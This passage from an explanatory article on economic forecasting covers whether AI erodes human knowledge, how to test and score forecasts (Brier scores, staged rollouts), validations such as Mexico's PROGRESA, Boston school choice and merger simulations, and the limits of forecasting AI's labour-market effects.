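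An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure it, and they note that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. Total collapse also depends on the assumption that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. If AI can generate some general knowledge, the worst outcome in the model is a low level of it instead of none. A gradual decline is therefore the safer forecast for most professions.

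In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations don't overlap and that the people within each one are identical and all make the same choice. Older people who pass on what they know, and people who enjoy learning for its own sake, would probably slow the decline. They might not stop it, because general knowledge goes out of date and somebody has to renew it.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite early signs of such a decline. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has fallen as people turn to AI for help. On Wikipedia, people read and write fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These figures measure contributions rather than knowledge, so little has been lost if most of the missing questions had already been answered. A forecaster should therefore count new problems solved in public separately from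 repeated questions.

People's results with AI can keep improving while their own skills decline, so an employer also has to test a random sample of staff without AI from time to time. If the scores fall, the forecaster can estimate when checking will become too costly, as in the example above, and the employer can raise the audit rate or pay for practice before then.

How quickly AI systems learn from people also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that pools what people know. It finds that some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. Specialised systems that learn from local or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting the paper considers, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least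 one respect. A forecaster who expects AI to make up for a fall in human contributions therefore needs to know how often the system retrains and whose knowledge it uses.

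## Checking a forecast against what happened

A model can be right when a system is deployed and wrong a year later, so an analyst has to start the work of checking it before the deployment and keep comparing it with events afterward.

### Designing the test

A testable forecast for the insurer that reviews hospital bills with AI might be that 60 per cent of hospitals in the reviewed regions will use coding software twelve months after the review begins, with an 80 per cent chance that the share is between 40 and 80 per cent. This specifies an outcome, a date and a range. A vaguer forecast, such as "hospitals will adapt", would look correct whether 5 or 95 per cent of them bought the software.

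The analyst should also write down a rival forecast that holds behaviour fixed, which here means that no hospital buys software and the program keeps rejecting 30 per cent of claims. If 3 per cent of hospitals buy the software, modelling their response made the forecast less accurate than assuming no change. Hospitals that read either forecast might act on it, so the analyst can leave both with an outsider until the year is over.

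The insurer can measure how hospitals respond by staging the rollout. Suppose it picks ten of its twenty regions at random to start in January and makes the other ten wait a year. The difference in spending between the two groups is the total effect of the review. In the waiting regions, the insurer can also run the program silently, recording what it would have rejected but paying the claims anyway. If the program would have rejected 30 per cent of claims there but rejects only 18 per cent where it is live, hospitals have changed what they submit. The silent run gives the effect the program would have on spending if hospitals didn't change their behaviour. Subtracting that from the total effect gives the effect of their response.

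The insurer should avoid announcing the schedule if it can, so that hospitals do not buy software early. It could also review every hospital in some regions and only half in others, to find out whether hospitals react to what their neighbours do.

### Scoring the two forecasts

Suppose each live region has $10 million of the claims in question, as in the original example, and no hospital in the waiting regions buys software. After a year, in seven of the live regions 30 per cent of hospitals use the software, and in the other three 80 per cent do, an average of 45 per cent. Under the earlier formula, a region saves 2.5 − 3.45q million dollars, where q is the share of its hospitals with software.

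| | Behaviour held fixed | Hospitals respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share with software | 0% | 60% | 45% |
| Average saving per region ($ million) | 2.50 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Squared error of the saving | 2.41 | 0.27 | |

The second forecast overestimated the response, but its squared error was one-ninth of the first forecast's. Its range of 40 to 80 per cent implies a result between a saving of $1.12 million and a loss of $0.26 million, and the actual result fell within those limits.

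The insurer may care mainly about whether the review saves money at all. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say the first forecast gave every region a 95 per cent chance of a saving and the second gave 70 per cent. Seven regions saved money, so the scores are

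behaviour fixed: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27
hospitals respond: 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21

Someone who knew nothing could have answered "50 per cent" every time and scored 0.25, which is better than the fixed-behaviour forecast did. If nine regions had saved money, the fixed-behaviour forecast would have beaten the other one, scoring 0.09 against 0.13. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. Lee recommends such scores for forecasts of AI's effect on jobs because they penalise confident mistakes.

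If the same companies sell software in all ten regions, the regions don't provide ten independent tests of a forecast. A price cut by one supplier could raise q in every region at once and make a lucky forecaster look skilled.

### Predicting choices under new rules

Economists have rarely tested structural models this way. One of the best tests used PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that from 1997 paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, a quarter of a typical family's income. For the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages received the programme and 186 did not.

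In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) estimated a model of family decisions using only families that had never been offered a school subsidy, then predicted attendance in the villages that had one. Many children could work for pay, so sending a child to school meant giving up a wage. A subsidy reduces the cost of attendance in the same way that a lower child wage would, so Todd and Wolpin could use differences in children's wages to estimate how families would respond to a subsidy.

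Nearly all younger children attended school anyway, so the real test was the 12- to 15-year-olds. The model predicted attendance rates of about three-quarters for both girls and boys, within one percentage point of the actual rates. Its predictions of the subsidy's effects were less accurate. For one group of girls, it predicted a gain of 10.1 points, and the measured gain was between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the comparison used. It predicted a similar gain for boys, but their measured gain was smaller and usually indistinguishable from zero. A forecast of no response might therefore have done just as well for boys, which comparing attendance rates alone would not have shown. The model also overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age.

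A possible weak point is the assumption that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's earnings. Todd and Wolpin could not relax it without data from after the programme began. They also simulated other designs, and calculated that spending the same budget only on sixth grade and above would increase the gain in years of schooling by about 25 per cent. The experiment supports their model but did not test this design.

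In 1982 a firm offered its older workers a bonus to retire. A structural model estimated on data from earlier years forecast the departures better than a purely statistical model did.

Families in Boston rank the public schools they want, and an algorithm assigns the places. In 2014 the city changed which schools each family could rank. For a typical applicant to K1, the first of two kindergarten grades, it removed sixteen schools, added about three and kept nine. Pathak and Shi (2014) published their predictions in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* before the change, so they could not adjust the model to fit the result. They used past rankings to estimate how much families cared about distance, test scores and other features, then simulated what families would choose from the new lists. The rival forecast was a rule of thumb that families first choose a child's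 current school, a sibling's school or a suitable language programme, then schools in the highest quality tier, and within a tier the nearest school.

Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, compared both forecasts with the results. The outcomes they compared included access, which is the chance that a child who wanted a place at a top-tier school would get one, and the number of children left without a place after the first round.

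| Error over 14 neighbourhoods | K1, choice model | K1, rule of thumb | K2, choice model | K2, rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, as forecast | 13 | 26 | 15 | 13 |
| Access, using the actual applicants | 5 | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| Children without a place, as forecast | 22 | 30 | 41 | 34 |
| Children without a place, using the actual applicants | 7 | 8 | 14 | 15 |

(Each figure is the square root of the summed squared errors, in percentage points for access and in children for places.)

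In the published forecasts, the choice model did better than its competition in K1 but slightly worse in K2. Its main problem was the forecast of who would apply. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children to continue into K2 from the grade below, but 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new K2 applicants and got 1,875. They had misunderstood how the district recorded children who moved up a grade, and a rising trend in new applications had reversed. Another office had changed a language test, so 15 per cent of K2 applicants qualified as English learners instead of the expected 31 per cent.

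When given the actual applicants, the choice model predicted every outcome better than the rule of thumb did, although only slightly better for unplaced children. Re-estimating it from the new choices barely improved its predictions, so families' preferences had hardly changed. The rule of thumb had predicted better in K2 because its errors about choices happened to offset the errors about applicants.

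Boston was also a favourable case for such a model because its algorithm gives families no reason to misstate their preferences. An analyst could therefore infer those preferences directly from the rankings, which would be much riskier with data such as hospital claims.

The published ranges were too narrow. For unplaced children in K2, only two of the fourteen results fell inside the model's 95 per cent ranges. A trial run on the year before the reform had given some warning, since only about 70 per cent of its results fell inside the ranges.

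The model was still useful for choosing between plans. Pathak and Shi ranked eight proposals using the actual applicants and the re-estimated model, and treated that ranking as correct. The original forecast put 16 per cent of the pairs of proposals in the wrong order, compared with 32 per cent for the rule of thumb.

### Predicting what rivals will do

Families in Boston could rank schools without considering how other families ranked them, but a firm's best price depends on what its competitors charge. When two firms with similar products merge, each has more reason to raise prices, because some of the customers it loses will go to its new partner. A *merger simulation* estimates how customers switch between products, then solves for the new prices at which no firm gains by changing its own prices.

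Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared merger simulations' predictions with actual fares after five American airline mergers in the 1980s and found that the predictions were generally inaccurate. Much of the error came from the assumption about how airlines compete. The standard method considers only each firm's own incentive to change its prices. If airlines start to follow one another's fares after a merger, the method won't account for this, even if its estimates of passengers' preferences are accurate.

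The choice of demand model also affects a forecast's accuracy. Weinberg and Hosken (2013), in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, simulated two mergers with several demand models each. One merger actually raised prices moderately, and the other left them essentially unchanged. Only some of the simulations came close to these results, so an analyst who had not named a demand model in advance could have picked the most accurate one after seeing the prices.

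The largest test covers 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues found that predicted price changes were typically larger than the real ones. Full simulations were still more effective than structural presumptions, the rules of thumb that treat a merger as harmful if it leaves a market too concentrated. The sample includes only mergers that went ahead. If regulators blocked other mergers that were more likely to raise prices, the simulations may overstate price increases more here than they would in a complete sample.

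Forecasts have repeatedly overestimated the size of a response, as with boys in Mexico, these mergers and the ordinary scoring rule in the Kenyan phone study. One plausible reason is that models that assume alert, well-informed players leave out people who never notice a change or don't bother to react. Three cases are too few to justify a general correction, but an analyst with no better information could reasonably report a range that extends further below the predicted size of the response than above it.

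### Moving a model to a new setting

An analyst often has data about one group and needs a forecast for another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested economic models of risk-taking against black-box algorithms, which look for patterns without any theory of choice. The data came from 44 groups of people who had stated how much guaranteed money they considered as good as a given lottery.

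When the training and test data came from the same group, the algorithms predicted better in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. The error of the better economic model was on average 6 per cent higher than that of a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. The economic model did better when each method was trained on one group and tested on another. Both methods could come close to the lowest error possible for the new group, but the random forest did much worse in its bad cases. Leaving out the top and bottom 5 per cent of cases, the ratio of a method's error to roughly that lowest possible error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for the economic model and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

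A simplified example from the paper shows why. People value a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this fact predicts $3 for every lottery, while an economic model is used to estimate how much people dislike risk. The next lottery pays $20 10 per cent of the time and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The economic model predicts about $10.80, and the decision tree still predicts $3.

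Economic models lost their advantage over black-box models in a subset of 30 groups from different countries who had nearly all valued the same lotteries. The two kinds of model transferred about equally well there, so economic theory helped when the choices were new, not when only the people were. If hospitals in another state face the same AI review, the choice is familiar, and a black-box model trained on the first state might forecast their response well. If the review instead paid hospitals for accurate coding, they would face a new kind of choice, and a structural model would probably forecast better.

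Andrews and colleagues used choices by real people, and Xu's benchmark gave a similar result with simulated economies. The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a similar finding for cash-transfer programmes like Mexico's, but adds that how broadly the result applies is still not established. The gap between the methods narrowed when the training data came from three groups instead of one, so varied data can replace some of the theory.

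### Why pilots mislead

A pilot observes real people using the real system, but its results can still be a poor forecast of a full deployment because the two differ in three ways.

Most pilots have few participants. If the insurer reviews ten hospitals and five buy software, the true share of hospitals that would buy it could plausibly be anything from about 20 to 80 per cent. Review stops saving money once 72 per cent of hospitals buy software, so the insurer cannot tell from this pilot whether to go ahead.

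In a pilot, rivals have not adjusted either. Suppose 1,000 researchers compete for 100 grants, and a funder gives 20 of them an AI tool that doubles their chance of winning, from 10 to 20 per cent. The pilot succeeds, but if all 1,000 get the tool, there are still only 100 grants, and everyone's chance is 10 per cent again. A larger pilot would not show this unless its participants made up a large share of the applicants. To measure the effect, the funder would have to give the tool to all the applicants in some fields and to none in others.

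People also need time to learn. If 5 per cent of hospitals have software after three months of review, the insurer is saving at a rate of $2.33 million a year. If the share reaches 90 per cent after two years, the insurer is losing $0.61 million a year. When the response is still growing at the end of a pilot, the last measurement is best read as a lower limit on the eventual response. Early results can also be too discouraging, since staff are often slow with a new tool.

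A short trial can give a result close to a programme's long-run effect. Todd and Wolpin's model implied that if families had been eligible for the Mexican subsidy since marriage, its effect on older children's attendance would have been only 0.5 to 1.5 points larger than in the first year. Villages waiting for the programme might have reacted early, which would bias the comparison, but officials took care not to tell them of plans to include them. The model fitted attendance about equally well before and after payments began elsewhere, so Todd and Wolpin found no strong evidence of an early reaction.

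### How far the record carries over to AI

The tests above had advantages that many AI forecasts lack. The Mexican subsidy was a fixed sum, Boston's families knew the new rules, and the results came in within about a year. An AI system may change several times in a year, and the people it affects may not know how it works.

Lee thinks the main difficulty with economic models is that researchers estimate them under conditions they have already observed. Extrapolation is harder when the set of tasks and occupations changes than when only their wages or costs change. Such a change goes beyond the transfers that Andrews and colleagues tested, where every choice was still a lottery with two prizes. Lee adds that machine learning also depends on observed data, and that few researchers have yet applied structural labour-market models to AI.

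Boston's problem with inputs is also likely to be worse for forecasts about AI. Forecasting jobs requires knowing which work AI affects, and there is no agreed measure of that. In *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the economist Torsten Slok compares five measures of exposure to AI. Two use records of what people do with AI tools, and the others use experts' judgements, ChatGPT's own ratings or job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Two analysts using the same model of employers could therefore publish opposite forecasts for tax preparers.

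The choice of outcome can also hide a forecast's errors. According to Lichtenberg, a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million American workers shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year, while the labour market as a whole looks stable. A forecast of "little change in employment" would be correct overall but miss this decline. Lee therefore wants forecasters to report results by occupation, region and type of worker. Lee also proposes scoring forecasts repeatedly and at several horizons, because official statistics appear late and are later revised. In the shared competitions Lee suggests, labour-market specialists would define the targets and teams would forecast them from common data. These competitions would slowly build a track record like the one merger simulations now have.

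The article's title comes from Anton Korinek, an organiser of a July 2026 statement called "We Must Act Now". Over 200 economists signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called for urgent work on the economics of such a change. The statement is good evidence that leading economists do not trust long-range forecasts of AI's total effect, but it has little bearing on whether an analyst can predict how 200 hospitals will react to one insurer's program next year. That kind of prediction is much closer to what the Mexican and Boston models did.

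### Questions to ask about a forecast

- **When did the analyst write it down, and which model did it name?** With several demand models to choose from, somebody can always find one that fits a merger afterwards.
- **Did it beat a forecast with no response?** For boys in Mexico, the structural model may not have.
- **Where do the other inputs come from?** Boston's forecasters understood families' choices but got the number of applicants wrong.
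- **Could two errors have cancelled out?** That is how a crude rule of thumb won in K2.
- **How often did past results fall inside the stated ranges?** In Boston's trial run, "95 per cent" meant about 70.
- **What does it assume about how rivals compete?** The airline simulations failed largely on this point.
- **Are the people new, or the choices?** Black-box predictions went badly wrong mainly when the lotteries changed.
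- **If it rests on a pilot, how many took part, had rivals reacted, and was behaviour still changing at the end?** The three-month result in the insurer example had the wrong sign.
- **Does the outcome cover the people most likely to be affected?** On Freelancer.com, nobody has yet measured whether the ablest workers lost jobs.
- **Which measure of AI exposure does it use, and would another reverse the answer?** For tax preparers and writers, it might.
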